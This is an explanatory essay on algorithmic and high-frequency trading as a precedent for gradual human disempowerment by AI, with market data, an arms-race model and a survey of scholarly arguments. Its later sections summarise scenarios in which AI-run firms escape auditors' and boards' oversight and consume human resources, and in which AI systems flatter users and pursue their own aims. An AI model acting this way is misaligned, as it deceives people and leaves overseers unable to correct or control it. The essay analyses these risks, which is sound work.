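# Algorithmic financial markets as a precedent for gradual human disempowerment

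## Who trades today, and what losing control would mean

In algorithmic trading, software decides some or all of an order's timing, price, size and venue. The practice developed alongside electronic exchanges in the late twentieth century. It now produces most of the orders in the large markets for shares and futures, often faster than any person can follow. Few other economic functions were handed to software so early or so fully. This makes trading a test case for a wider worry about AI called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over society's main systems through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover. Some people see trading software as a tool that its owners still control, while others see a social function that has already begun to operate beyond human understanding. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how an order becomes a trade.

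### The order book

For each share or contract, an exchange keeps an order book, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell. Suppose one company's book holds an offer to buy 400 shares at €20.00, and offers to sell 300 at €20.01 and 600 at €20.02. Nothing trades, because no buyer will pay what any seller asks. Then someone sends an order to buy 500 shares immediately, at the best prices available. The exchange's matching software gives that buyer the 300 at €20.01 and another 200 at €20.02, so the lowest selling price rises by a cent. If the buyer acted on a good sales figure that few others had noticed, the price now reflects some of that information, a process economists call price discovery.

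A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, here at €20.00 and €20.01, and earns the gap, or spread. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, the central banks' own bank), explains that the spread is what a customer in a hurry pays to pass risk to someone else. The market maker's main danger is trading with a customer who knows more. If bad news breaks and the offer to buy at €20.00 is still standing, someone will sell into it. So market makers cancel and replace their offers constantly, and slow ones lose money to fast ones. Most exchanges also fill the earliest order first among those at the same price, which is another advantage of being fast.

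### From the floor to the server

People once did all this by voice and hand. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a "specialist" kept the order book for each share and traded on his own account when buyers or sellers were missing. Futures traders shouted bids and offers to each other in pits. Nasdaq put dealers' prices on screens in 1971, and Toronto began matching orders by computer in 1977. For some years computers mostly replaced clerks, and people still typed in the orders.

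Decisions by governments and exchanges then opened the way for trading software. US share prices moved from fractions of a dollar to cents in 2001, and new rules pushed exchanges to compete for trading in the same shares. The NYSE's portion of the volume in its own listed shares fell from 79 per cent in 2005 to 25 per cent in 2009. Europe opened its exchanges to similar competition in 2007. When a share trades in many places at once, finding the best price is a job best done by a computer. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) suggests that splitting trading across venues encouraged algorithms, and that fast traders may have made the split workable by linking the venues. A study on the research list of the US futures regulator, the CFTC, found that when crude oil futures went electronic in 2006, financial institutions' trading within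 the day grew massively, and liquidity and pricing improved.

The pandemic closed the NYSE floor on 23 March 2020, but trading continued electronically in heavy volume. Although SIFMA (2020), the US securities industry's trade association, called the closure the ultimate symbol of unprecedented times, it examined whether the NYSE was losing market share.

The automation of trading is still uneven. Customers in the currency market still use the telephone for large trades and for contracts with unusual terms, according to BIS (2025). In futures on the S&P 500 share index, *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) found that automated systems accounted for 77 per cent of the volume in plain contracts but only 32 per cent in spread trades, which combine several contracts in one deal.

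### What the software does

A client decides to buy or sell a fixed amount, and an execution algorithm works out how to carry out that decision. BIS gives the example of a "parent" order for $100 million that the software cuts into 100 "child" orders of $1 million each. Orders are split because larger ones move the price more. In the order book, an order for 500 shares moved the price by a cent, and one for 200,000 would have moved it much further. But splitting an order takes time, and the price may move against the client in the meantime. BIS calls this an execution trilemma, since no strategy can at once minimise the effect on the price, minimise exposure to market moves and guarantee that the order gets done.

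The research firm Greenwich (2021) listed the types of trading algorithms that equity investors used most in 2020. "Implementation shortfall" algorithms aim to stay close to the price at the moment the investor decided to trade. VWAP algorithms trade in step with the market's volume to match the volume-weighted average price. "Dark only" algorithms send orders only to venues that do not display them.

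High-frequency trading (HFT) is algorithmic trading by firms that compete on reaction time, hold positions briefly and send very many orders. They trade mainly with their own money, many of them as market makers. *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020), by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, sets out three features that define HFT in EU law. The firm uses infrastructure that minimises delay, such as a computer in the exchange's own data centre. Its system starts, generates, routes or executes orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". It also sends an average of at least two messages a second in a single instrument, or four across a whole venue. Two messages a second is about 61,000 messages about one share over an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day. The United States has had no equivalent definition. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency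 Trading* (2014) describes HFT as a term "without a precise legal or regulatory definition".

People write the strategies that execution algorithms and conventional HFT systems follow. Software that uses reinforcement learning finds its own strategy by trial and error, guided by rewards. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the Wharton economist Goldstein describes a common form called Q-learning. The software keeps a table of the expected payoff for each action in each market state, and updates the entry for an action after trying it. It experiments often at first, and later mostly takes the action with the highest expected payoff. People still choose the reward, the permitted actions and the speed of updating, so Goldstein goes a little far in writing that such software does not follow its owners' instructions. But they don't choose the strategy it learns, and they may not foresee it.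 Goldstein points out that researchers have no data on which market players rely on which algorithms, so how much real trading works this way is unknown outside the firms.

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction, would further expand the work that machines do in trading. An agent might read company filings, form a trade idea, check it against risk limits and send the order. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, thinks the most plausible near-term outcome is "bounded autonomy", in which agents work as supervised assistants within limits that people set.

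### How much of the trading is automated

The official and scholarly figures come from different years and count different things.

| Market and period | Share | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU shares, 2018–2019 | HFT about 60% | Trading on exchanges and similar venues, under the EU legal definition | ESMA |
| EU shares, May 2013 | HFT 24% or 43% | Value traded in 100 stocks, by type of firm or by how briefly orders last | Bouveret and colleagues |
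| Futures on the US exchange group CME, November 2016 to October 2018 | Currencies 84.4%, share indices 73.7%, interest rates 71.2%, metals 67.6%, energy 66.5%, agriculture 55.5% | Volume traded through automated systems of any speed | Haynes and Roberts |
| Spot currencies, 2020 | 10–20% | Estimated turnover through execution algorithms only | BIS |
| All foreign exchange, April 2025 | 59% | Electronic trading, whether a person or software sends the order | BIS |
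| EU bonds, third quarter of 2019 | About 80% | Algorithmic trading other than HFT, on trading venues | ESMA |

The evidence is thinnest for government bonds. ESMA's figure covers bonds in general, and it shows trading as almost wholly non-algorithmic until mid-2019, then jumping to that peak within a couple of quarters. A change that fast may reflect one big venue, or a change in labelling, as much as any change in how people traded. HFT in bonds was marginal throughout. CME's interest-rate futures, some of which are contracts on US Treasury notes, are better documented, but they are not the bonds themselves.

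*Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, an undated trade-press article from WatersTechnology, puts HFT at just over half of US share volume. For Europe it gives "24% to 43%". Bouveret and colleagues got those two figures by measuring the same month in two ways, so they are not a range of uncertainty or a spread between countries.

Their study best explains why claims that machines do "70 per cent of trading" are so hard to compare. When the researchers counted only firms whose main business was HFT, these made up 24 per cent of the value traded, 30 per cent of the trades and 58 per cent of the orders. When they counted any participant whose orders in a stock were short-lived enough, the shares rose to 43, 49 and 76 per cent. The figures therefore range from about a quarter to three quarters for the same stocks in the same month. Counting by firm misses the HFT desks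 of investment banks, while counting by order lifetime includes some of the banks' slower business for clients. The share of orders is the highest under both methods because fast traders cancel so many of them.

Each trade also has two sides, so the automated share of trading can be correctly measured in more than one way. If software is on both sides of 50 per cent of volume, on one side of 40 per cent and on neither side of 10 per cent, then automated traders do 70 per cent of all buying and selling. They take part in 90 per cent of the volume and trade with each other in 50 per cent.

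Automation's share also looks larger when measured by trades instead of contracts. Gizmodo, citing another CFTC study, reported that automation made up at least 70 per cent of trades in all but one of eight futures markets, the exception being livestock. Haynes and Roberts, measuring by volume, found shares below 70 per cent in agriculture, energy and metals, though different dates and market groupings may explain part of the difference.

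Some trading also happens away from any public order book. ESMA (2026) found that on-book trading made up 75 to 80 per cent of EU share volume between 2022 and 2025. If HFT did 60 per cent of on-book trading and none elsewhere, it would account for 45 to 48 per cent of the total. The currency market turned over $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025, according to BIS's *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025). Dealers in that market match more than 80 per cent of customers' trades inside their own books.

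It seems safe to say that software sends most orders and takes part in most trades on the large share and futures exchanges. The figures for currencies and bonds support only a much weaker claim.

### A pension order, step by step

A nurse pays into a workplace pension, and some of that money ends up buying shares in one company. The numbers in this example are made up but typical.

1. The nurse decides very little. She may pick a fund when she joins and never look at it again. Her horizon is thirty years.
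2. The scheme's trustees, who must act for its members, decide how much of the money goes into shares and how much into bonds. They meet every quarter and rethink the split every few years.
3. The trustees hire an asset manager and agree a mandate, the written terms that tell the manager what it may do. This one might allow European shares, rule out tobacco and cap the distance from an index. Negotiating it takes months, and it then runs for years.
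4. A portfolio manager at that firm decides, over a morning, to buy 200,000 shares at about €20, a €4 million purchase. In an index fund, a rule would have produced the order overnight.
5. A dealer at the same firm chooses a broker's VWAP algorithm and tells it to finish within four hours. This takes a minute or two. Unless someone steps in later, it is the last human decision about this particular order.
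6. The algorithm cuts the order into 500 pieces of 400 shares, one every 29 seconds on average. For each piece it selects the moment, the venue, and whether to wait in the book or take an existing offer. These choices take milliseconds.
7. The exchange matches one piece, in well under a thousandth of a second, with an HFT firm's offer to sell 400 shares at €20.01. Staff at that firm spent weeks writing and testing the strategy and capped how much stock it may hold. None of them approves this sale, or is likely ever to look at it.

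The HFT firm had probably posted its offer only a short time before. In the European data of Bouveret and colleagues, HFT firms changed or cancelled 40 per cent of their orders in less than 0.2 seconds. The firm will not want to keep its new position for long either. Haynes and Roberts found that large automated futures traders often closed positions within a minute of opening them.

The sums are small. If 300 of the 500 pieces take existing offers, the scheme pays half a cent a share above the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, which adds €600. It saves €400 on the other 200, which wait in the order book and are bought at half a cent below the midpoint. If the price drifts up by an average of one cent during the four hours, the scheme pays €2,000 more, so how well the algorithm hides the order matters more to the nurse than the spread.

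No human is in the loop in the strict sense, because nobody approves each action before it takes effect. People approve the general instructions and then look at the results. The dealer can watch the order's progress and cancel it. The portfolio manager sees an average price that evening. The trustees see a quarterly report in which this order is a fraction of one line, and the nurse gets an annual statement.

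### What disempowerment would mean here

The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes even if no AI system ever seized power. They call a social system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, and they distinguish two ways it can stay aligned. Explicit alignment works through deliberate acts such as votes, purchases and rules. Implicit alignment comes from the system's need for human work and thought. For example, an exchange that runs on brokers and clerks has to keep them willing to work there. Software weakens implicit alignment and may in time weaken explicit alignment as well. Disempowerment could be relative, with people still prosperous but steering less and less of the economy, or absolute, with people unable to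 secure basic needs. Trading by itself could plausibly illustrate only the relative form. Kulveit and colleagues mention trading only in passing, among the "small amount of choices" that people have already delegated, and they hold that human decisions still guide most economic activity.

On the tool reading, human principals (the people or bodies on whose behalf trades are made) still own automated trading and steer it through firms, mandates and regulation. The nurse's order supports this fairly well. Every step down to the dealer's screen has a person with a stated job, the algorithm received its quantity and deadline from outside, and the law holds firms to account for what their systems do. Nobody inspects each of the 500 pieces, but people can control an engine without inspecting each stroke. The service may also be better than the one it replaced. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic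 Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), from the US securities regulator, concluded that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions.

The early-case reading holds that automated trading is already a social function that runs faster and more opaquely than people can follow. When the pension scheme's algorithm traded with another firm's, the price came from an interaction that no one at either firm designed or watched. In most of the futures contracts that Haynes and Roberts studied, the share of volume with software on both sides was growing. Each firm may understand its own program and still be unable to explain how thousands of them behave together. The same SEC report adds that some types of algorithmic trading may worsen periods of unusual stress. The usual example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within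 minutes.

These readings agree on most of the facts. They differ on whether control means setting the terms in advance and owning the results, or being able to follow and redirect events while they happen. People could control a market in one sense and not the other, and a single verdict would hide that difference. Five narrower tests are easier to apply to the evidence.

1. Who sets the purpose? The tool reading needs an unbroken line from the saver's interests to the order. The weak points are the proxies along the way. A VWAP algorithm can match its benchmark perfectly on a day when buying at all was a mistake, and a learning system pursues whatever its reward measures.
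2. Who receives the gains? Spreads, fees and investment returns all go to someone. If HFT owners gain at savers' expense, that is a transfer between people, possibly an unfair one. It would count towards disempowerment only if it also left people in general with less say over what markets do.
3. Who can explain outcomes, and how soon? An explanation that arrives after five months can support a lawsuit or a new rule, but it can't limit the damage on the day. The useful comparison is between the time an explanation takes and the time harm takes to spread.
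4. Who can intervene? A dealer can cancel an order and an exchange can halt a share. The currency market has less to fall back on: BIS notes that spot trading has no market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch, so each provider and user must supply its own. Stopping a market is also a cruder power than steering it, and it doesn't require anyone to understand what went wrong.
5. Could people take the function back? Kulveit and colleagues worry most about losses that are effectively irreversible. In March 2020 the NYSE could do without its floor overnight. Doing without its computers would take traders with skills that few now practise, and probably a much smaller volume of trading. The telephone dealers of the currency market show that some of the older capacity survives, at least where trades are large or unusual.

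## Why competition removes people from decisions, and whether ownership keeps them in charge

Whether people could take trading back depends partly on why they handed it over. Firms automated one desk at a time, each for its own commercial reasons, and software now sends most of the orders. No government or exchange decided that people should stop handling individual orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar process across the economy, and they think it could end with people permanently losing their influence.

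### From cheaper software to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues start from the present economy, in which people do most of the producing and most of the buying. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has taken around 60 per cent of it for over a century. In their example, coffee reaches the shop without anyone having to vote for it, because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it and customers earn money from their own work to pay for it. This is implicit alignment, and they think people underrate it because no one has ever lived without it.

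If AI does the growing, shipping and brewing more cheaply, wages fall and people can buy less. Explicit alignment weakens too, since a strike can't hurt a company with no staff, and a boycott by people with little money won't hurt it much. Where markets already reward something harmful, AI systems may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. The trouble also spreads from one social system to another. Companies with more money can buy more political influence, and looser rules then let them automate further. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this drift can happen even when every AI system meets its own specification.

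"Gradual Disempowerment" gives four reasons why firms would replace people with AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. Firms can copy software for the cost of the computing power, whereas a skilled employee takes years to train. Employing people involves wage floors, safety rules and payroll taxes, and AI systems have few equivalents. And once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, much as few people now learn to trade on an exchange floor, so firms need the software sooner.

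In relative disempowerment, people would live on shares they own or payments from the state, and good growth figures could hide their loss of influence. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if producers stopped maintaining supply chains that only humans need.

Kulveit and colleagues mention trading in passing as a choice already delegated, alongside product recommendation and logistics. Their only other remark about markets of this kind concerns a future of absolute disempowerment, in which financial markets "might move too quickly for human participants to engage with them" and the economy as a whole becomes too complex for people to understand or regulate.

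So they don't offer trading as a precedent. The remark about speed also doesn't fit well under absolute disempowerment. Markets already move too quickly for human traders to react first, and that alone hasn't made bread or housing unaffordable for anyone. Speed could at most contribute to such an outcome alongside something else, such as machines outbidding people for land. Trading is a much better test of an earlier step in the argument, the claim that competition forces firms to take people out of decisions. Economists have a precise model of how competition does this.

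### A race that no firm can leave alone

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces the race for speed to a rule of market design. Exchanges trade continuously and process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. This rule rewards being first even when every firm learns the same news at the same moment.

Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at €20.00 and to sell 1,000 at €20.01, and the share is worth the midpoint, €20.005. The price of a related futures contract then jumps, and every trading firm's computer calculates that the share is now worth five cents more, or €20.055. The offer to sell at €20.01 is now stale, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it while four rivals send orders to buy. The exchange handles messages in the order they arrive. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival buys the 1,000 shares at 4.5 cents below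 their value and the market maker loses €45. Traders call this "picking off" or "sniping" a stale quote.

The winning rival had no information that the market maker lacked. Even if all five firms are equally fast, the market maker loses four times out of five, because its one message is racing against four from its rivals.

The cost of these losses ends up in the spread. Let *i* be the number of investors' orders an hour, and *h* what each order pays the market maker, which is half the spread on 1,000 shares. Let *j* be the number of price jumps an hour that make a quote worth sniping, and *L* the market maker's loss each time a rival wins. There are *N* equally fast firms, and each spends *c* an hour on staying fast. One of them makes the market and the others wait to snipe. Their hourly profits are:

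Market maker: *i* × *h* − *j* × *L* × (*N* − 1)/*N* − *c*

Each rival: *j* × *L* × 1/*N* − *c*

The market maker collects from investors, loses the race after a jump with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, and pays for its equipment. Each rival wins one race in *N* and pays the same for equipment. Any firm can take either role, so both must be equally profitable, which sets the spread so that *i* × *h* equals *j* × *L*. New firms join while either role is profitable, so profits in both fall to zero.

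Now add the market maker's profit to those of all *N* − 1 rivals. Whatever the market maker loses to sniping, the rivals gain, so those terms cancel. What remains is:

*i* × *h* = *N* × *c*

Investors' payments through the spread equal the whole industry's spending on speed.

In a simple example, investors send 90 orders an hour and pay half a cent a share, or €5 an order. The price jumps by five cents ten times an hour. Five firms each spend €90 an hour to stay fast.

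| Euros per hour | Market maker | Each of four rivals | All five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received from investors | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Lost or gained by sniping | −360 | 90 | 0 |
| Spent on speed | −90 | −90 | −450 |
| Profit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cheaper technology would not save investors anything. If the cost of staying fast halved to €45, ten firms would race instead of five, and together they would still spend €450. It would not help if every firm got faster either, because a stale quote would still be worth €45 to whichever firm reached it first.

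If the five firms agreed to stop spending on speed, they would still be evenly matched, and each would keep the €90 an hour it now spends. But any one of them could break the agreement, spend €90, win all ten races and clear €360. Each firm knows that the others have the same incentive. If only one firm stops spending, it saves €90 but loses the €90 it was winning. The other four then make €112.50 each before costs, which leaves room for a newcomer, and investors pay the same spread as before.

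A market maker that asked a person to approve each cancellation would lose all ten races an hour instead of eight. Sniping would then cost it the full €450 that it earns from investors, leaving nothing for the person's wages. Widening the spread to 1.2 cents would leave it with €100 an hour after sniping losses if investors kept trading with it, but they would go to another firm quoting one cent. This is an example of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which removes the person even though nobody wants that result for its own sake.

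The model is a limited basis for judging automated trading in general. It assigns no value to prices that reflect news sooner, and it compares fast firms with each other, so it can't show whether investors paid more or less when people were the market makers. The size of the prize for winning a race also has to be measured, and researchers have since timed real races using exchanges' message records.

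Budish and colleagues propose to end the race by changing the rule. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. If the fastest firm is ahead by a ten-thousandth of a second, its lead matters only for news that breaks in the last thousandth of the interval. If several firms go after the same stale offer, they have to bid against each other, which pushes the price towards the share's new value. People still wouldn't decide individual trades, because a tenth of a second is too short for a person to consider an order. But they can evidently lose those decisions and still have the power to redesign the market, provided that someone with authority over exchanges chooses to use it.

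### Companies that trade mainly with each other

Budish and colleagues describe competition that wastes money, but Critch and Russell (2023) tell a story in which similar pressures end with human survival in doubt. The story appears in *TASRA*, their classification of large-scale risks from AI. Software companies develop an assistant that helps managers run their firms, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that keep people in central roles can't match their competitors' prices, and almost all of them automate or close. For some time life improves. Goods get cheaper, and many of the people who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire.

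Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing then begin to deal mostly with each other, forming what Critch and Russell call a "production web". Together they can make everything they need, so they no longer depend on outside businesses. Auditors can't follow what they are doing, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time the answer is clear, the production web is using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people rely on it for their basic needs and have no safe way to stop it.

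Critch had told versions of this story before, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In one version managers lose their jobs first, in another engineers do, and in a third the banks automate themselves to keep up, but all three end the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Correcting a single company or AI system would therefore achieve little, and changing the rules under which they all deal with each other is often a better remedy.

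The speed race fits that description well. Investors pay the same even if a market maker and its rival swap roles or any one firm drops out. The batch auction is also the kind of remedy Critch has in mind, because it would work without making any firm more public-spirited.

The rest of the production web has a weaker counterpart in trading. Critch and Russell describe two pressures behind it: companies automate to work faster, and they prefer automated partners so that they can close deals faster. Trading firms clearly face the first pressure, but a market maker has no reason to prefer fast partners. In the example, slow investors bring it €450 an hour and fast rivals take €360 away. Fast firms also can't survive by trading only with each other. Without investors, the market maker would have no income and would withdraw its quotes, leaving its rivals nothing to snipe. The fast firms no longer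 depend on people's reactions, but they still depend on outside money, much of it people's savings. This gives savers some protection, but not much, because the industry needs their orders but doesn't need them to understand what it does.

A reader of Critch's post objected that his stories assume businesses always make the most efficient change. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may turn against automation. Evidence from trading can't settle this dispute for other industries, because a slow market maker sees its losses the same day, while a slow insurer or builder might survive for a decade.

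Critch and Russell cite the Flash Crash of 2010 as a real case in which many firms' algorithms together caused harm and no one in particular was responsible. They note that people were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage, but worry that this may not always be possible.

### Who keeps the money, and who steers

The companies in the production web presumably have shareholders, and it isn't obvious why those shareholders lose control. In Critch's earlier versions, each company aims at something like maximum production. In the 2023 version, the software has picked up a mixture of aims, including profit, size, market share and status, by imitating human executives. In both cases the companies eventually stop serving their owners. Competition alone doesn't explain this, because a firm can compete while sending its profits to its owners.

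In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, Tom Davidson objects to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own land, companies and computers, and that AI can invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, these may fall to subsistence level, because computing power, and therefore the number of AI workers, can grow quickly. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own capital themselves, since a person can compete by letting AI make money for her with no oversight.

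He expects this to concentrate power greatly, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. Technically aligned AI might still leave all of humanity disempowered, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad in itself, since well-aligned AI might decide better than people do, and refusing to let it could be a serious mistake. Because the process would be gradual, people could study it as it happened and respond with better knowledge than they have now.

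Trading supports his narrow point about ownership. The owner of an HFT firm keeps title to the profits even if software handles every order. In the example, competition removes human approval from the cancellation but does not change who owns the firm. The fact that a decision is too fast for people therefore does not by itself imply that they have lost ownership.

The same example also shows a limit of ownership. Five owners collect €450 an hour from investors and spend all of it on speed. Each owner can decide her firm's instructions, claim its profits, and sell or close it, but she can't by herself slow the race that determines which instructions are profitable. To slow it, the owners would need to act together, or an exchange or regulator would need to act for them. Davidson thinks this kind of coordination would be fairly easy for a few governments and AI companies with truthful AI advisers.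 It would be harder for trading firms, because new ones can enter whenever there is a profit.

Davidson also sets out the best version of the opposing case he can find, and says it convinces him more than he expected. In this scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of businesses adapting AI for different customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they don't serve their users faithfully either. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down future risks, and they grow comfortable letting AI systems spend resources on the systems' own aims. Careful investors hold on to their share for a while, but there are fewer of them every year. People still own things, but they lose out because the AI systems acting in their name don't really act for them.

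Kulveit responds to arguments like Davidson's by asking whom the AI would serve. Saying that "we" will ask a wise and loyal AI what to do leaves this unclear. An AI adviser may also have to satisfy the company that built it and the government that supervises it, so it could refuse to help a citizen who asks how to force a change of government.

The nurse's pension order raises the same difficulty without any advanced AI. The algorithm can serve the dealer well and still do little for the nurse, who is several intermediaries away. Asset managers and trustees caused this problem long before software did, and automation does not necessarily make it worse. But the nurse has a claim on the returns and almost no say in how others earn them, so "the owner keeps control" means very little without specifying which owner.

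David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the ownership objection with historical examples in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. Kings with absolute power became figureheads. Duvenaud fears that human owners could likewise be only nominally in charge of a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, while they produce nothing and understand little. Others might then stop respecting their property rights in practice. He expects things to look good at first, perhaps for a long time, until land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it.

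He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever, and his examples don't quite supply one. Aristocrats and kings lost power to merchants, manufacturers and parliaments, all of them human. The history shows that owning the old sources of wealth doesn't secure a share of the new ones. Davidson could accept that, since he too expects power to move from many people to a few. The floor specialists of the New York Stock Exchange also had a privileged position, and the firms that took over their business belong to people.

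Trading can therefore show whether owners keep the proceeds of decisions they no longer make, and how much of those proceeds reaches the people whose savings are invested. But we can't learn from it whether property rights would survive in the economy Duvenaud imagines, because courts and police forces run by people have always backed the owners' claims.

### Resistance and correction

People who see their influence shrinking may do something about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios mostly ignore this. He examines two of them, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and finds only positive feedback, in which each change reinforces the next. The scenarios leave out open conflict and negative feedback, which would slow or reverse the process, and they show people as onlookers while their society slides towards disaster.

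Jedlička thinks history makes such passivity unlikely. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. The same technology also develops differently under different institutions, and he expects the European Union, China and the United States to keep diverging over AI. People may even react before the technology arrives. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. Their reaction could then redirect the technology or stop it.

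Jedlička's charge is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss opposition but expect it to fail. They argue that a state with AI-run surveillance and policing could stop protests before they had any effect. They also argue that people can't safely rely on one part of society to correct another. If the state supports people who no longer earn wages, for example, it gains power over them and needs their taxes less. Jedlička acknowledges the passage on policing but thinks it gives conflict too small a role. He also notes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, doesn't offer his historical comparisons as predictions, and allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any revolt.

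The history of trading supports Jedlička's view that technology doesn't set its own course. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people can choose to walk through. In the markets, new government rules on prices and competition helped push firms to adopt the technology. Public institutions can therefore be part of the positive feedback, even when they act deliberately and for defensible reasons.

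Trading offers little evidence about whether the public would resist disempowerment. The speed race costs savers a fraction of a cent per share, inside a fund that most of them rarely look at, so they have little reason to protest. People who lost their livelihoods, or felt that software was running their lives, might react quite differently.

It is easier to observe whether experts and officials can correct a market. In 2015, Budish and colleagues identified a specific fault and proposed a repair that wouldn't require anyone to give up computers or understand each trade. Eleven years later, most exchanges still trade continuously and fill the earliest order first. They also rent space in their data centres to the firms racing to trade first, so they have little commercial reason to change. Regulators could overrule them, but whether they should depends a good deal on how much the race costs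 investors and what investors get in return.

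## What market data show about service, gains and steering

The first thing investors get in return is cheaper trading. The best evidence comes from a change at the New York Stock Exchange. Until 2003, clerks working for the specialist in each share typed its best buying and selling prices into the system by hand, and they could barely keep up. The exchange then let its software publish those prices whenever the order book changed, a system called autoquote. Specialists still executed most trades manually, but trading algorithms could now see immediately when an offer had gone or a spread had widened.

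Autoquote began with six large shares on 29 January 2003, spread to more than 200 others over the next two months, and reached the rest on 27 May. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used these staggered dates to separate the effect of algorithms from everything else that happened in the market that spring. Across 1,082 shares, they compared those that already had autoquote with those that did not yet have it. They couldn't tell which orders came from software, so they used the number of electronic messages per dollar of trading as a stand-in. Messages rose by about 50 per cent in the most active fifth of shares, a jump that people alone are unlikely to have produced.

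Trading in the largest fifth of companies became a little cheaper. The displayed half-spread narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of 1 per cent), against an average of 5.31 for 2001 to 2005. The half-spread that investors actually paid narrowed by 0.17 basis points, against an average of 3.67. On a $10,000 purchase, that saved 17 cents out of $3.67. The saving looks small partly because it reflects one step in automation, not the whole move from floor trading to computers. Hendershott and colleagues found no clear effect in the smallest companies. Most of these received autoquote on the same day, so there was little to compare them with.

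They had expected algorithms to cut costs by undercutting the specialists. Instead, whoever supplied the standing offers earned more per trade. The half-spread that an investor pays has two parts:

half-spread paid = what the market maker keeps + what the market maker loses when the price moves

Suppose an investor buys at €20.01 while the midpoint is €20.005, and five minutes later the midpoint is €20.008. The investor pays the market maker half a cent over the midpoint. The market maker loses 0.3 cents of that to the price move and keeps 0.2. With autoquote, algorithms could withdraw stale offers sooner, so these losses fell by more than the spread did, and the traders posting offers kept the difference. Hendershott and colleagues suspect that the first algorithms had little competition because rival algorithms took time to build. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading,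 Price Efficiency and Welfare*, found a similar split in a laboratory market. When they replaced some human traders with algorithms that posted standing offers, total gains from trading rose, but the remaining humans got none of the increase.

Later, faster machines probably did not bring comparable savings. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms then still competed over thousandths of a second at best. The savings are therefore a weak argument for cutting reaction times by further millionths of a second, though they are a good argument for using computers to trade.

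### Quicker prices and less research

Markets also produce prices, which help companies and investors decide where to put money. *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013) examines how HFT affects these prices, using Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009 that identified trades by 26 HFT firms in 120 stocks. These firms accounted for about 42 per cent of trading in the large companies' stocks and 18 per cent in those of the small companies.

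Brogaard and colleagues treated each share's price as the sum of two things:

price = lasting value + temporary error

A pension fund's large order might push a share from €20.00 to €20.03. If the price later settles at €20.01, one cent of the rise was a lasting change that reflected information, and the other two were temporary pressure from the order. The researchers estimated both components second by second and found that, overall, HFT firms traded in the direction of the lasting changes and against the temporary ones. In the example, they would tend to sell to the fund as the price overshot, which would limit the fund's costs. The pattern was generally stronger on the most volatile tenth of days. HFT firms also supplied more liquidity than they took in the periods around 209 announcements of US economic news, although an average over many announcements can't show how they would behave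 in a sudden crash.

The benefit may still be small, because the HFT firms could predict prices only three or four seconds ahead. A company deciding whether to build a factory gains almost nothing from a share price that is right three seconds sooner. Brogaard and colleagues accept that society could lose if the news would have reached the price anyway, since HFT firms profit from it at slower investors' expense. They also had no market without HFT for comparison, and their data excluded the large banks' HFT desks.

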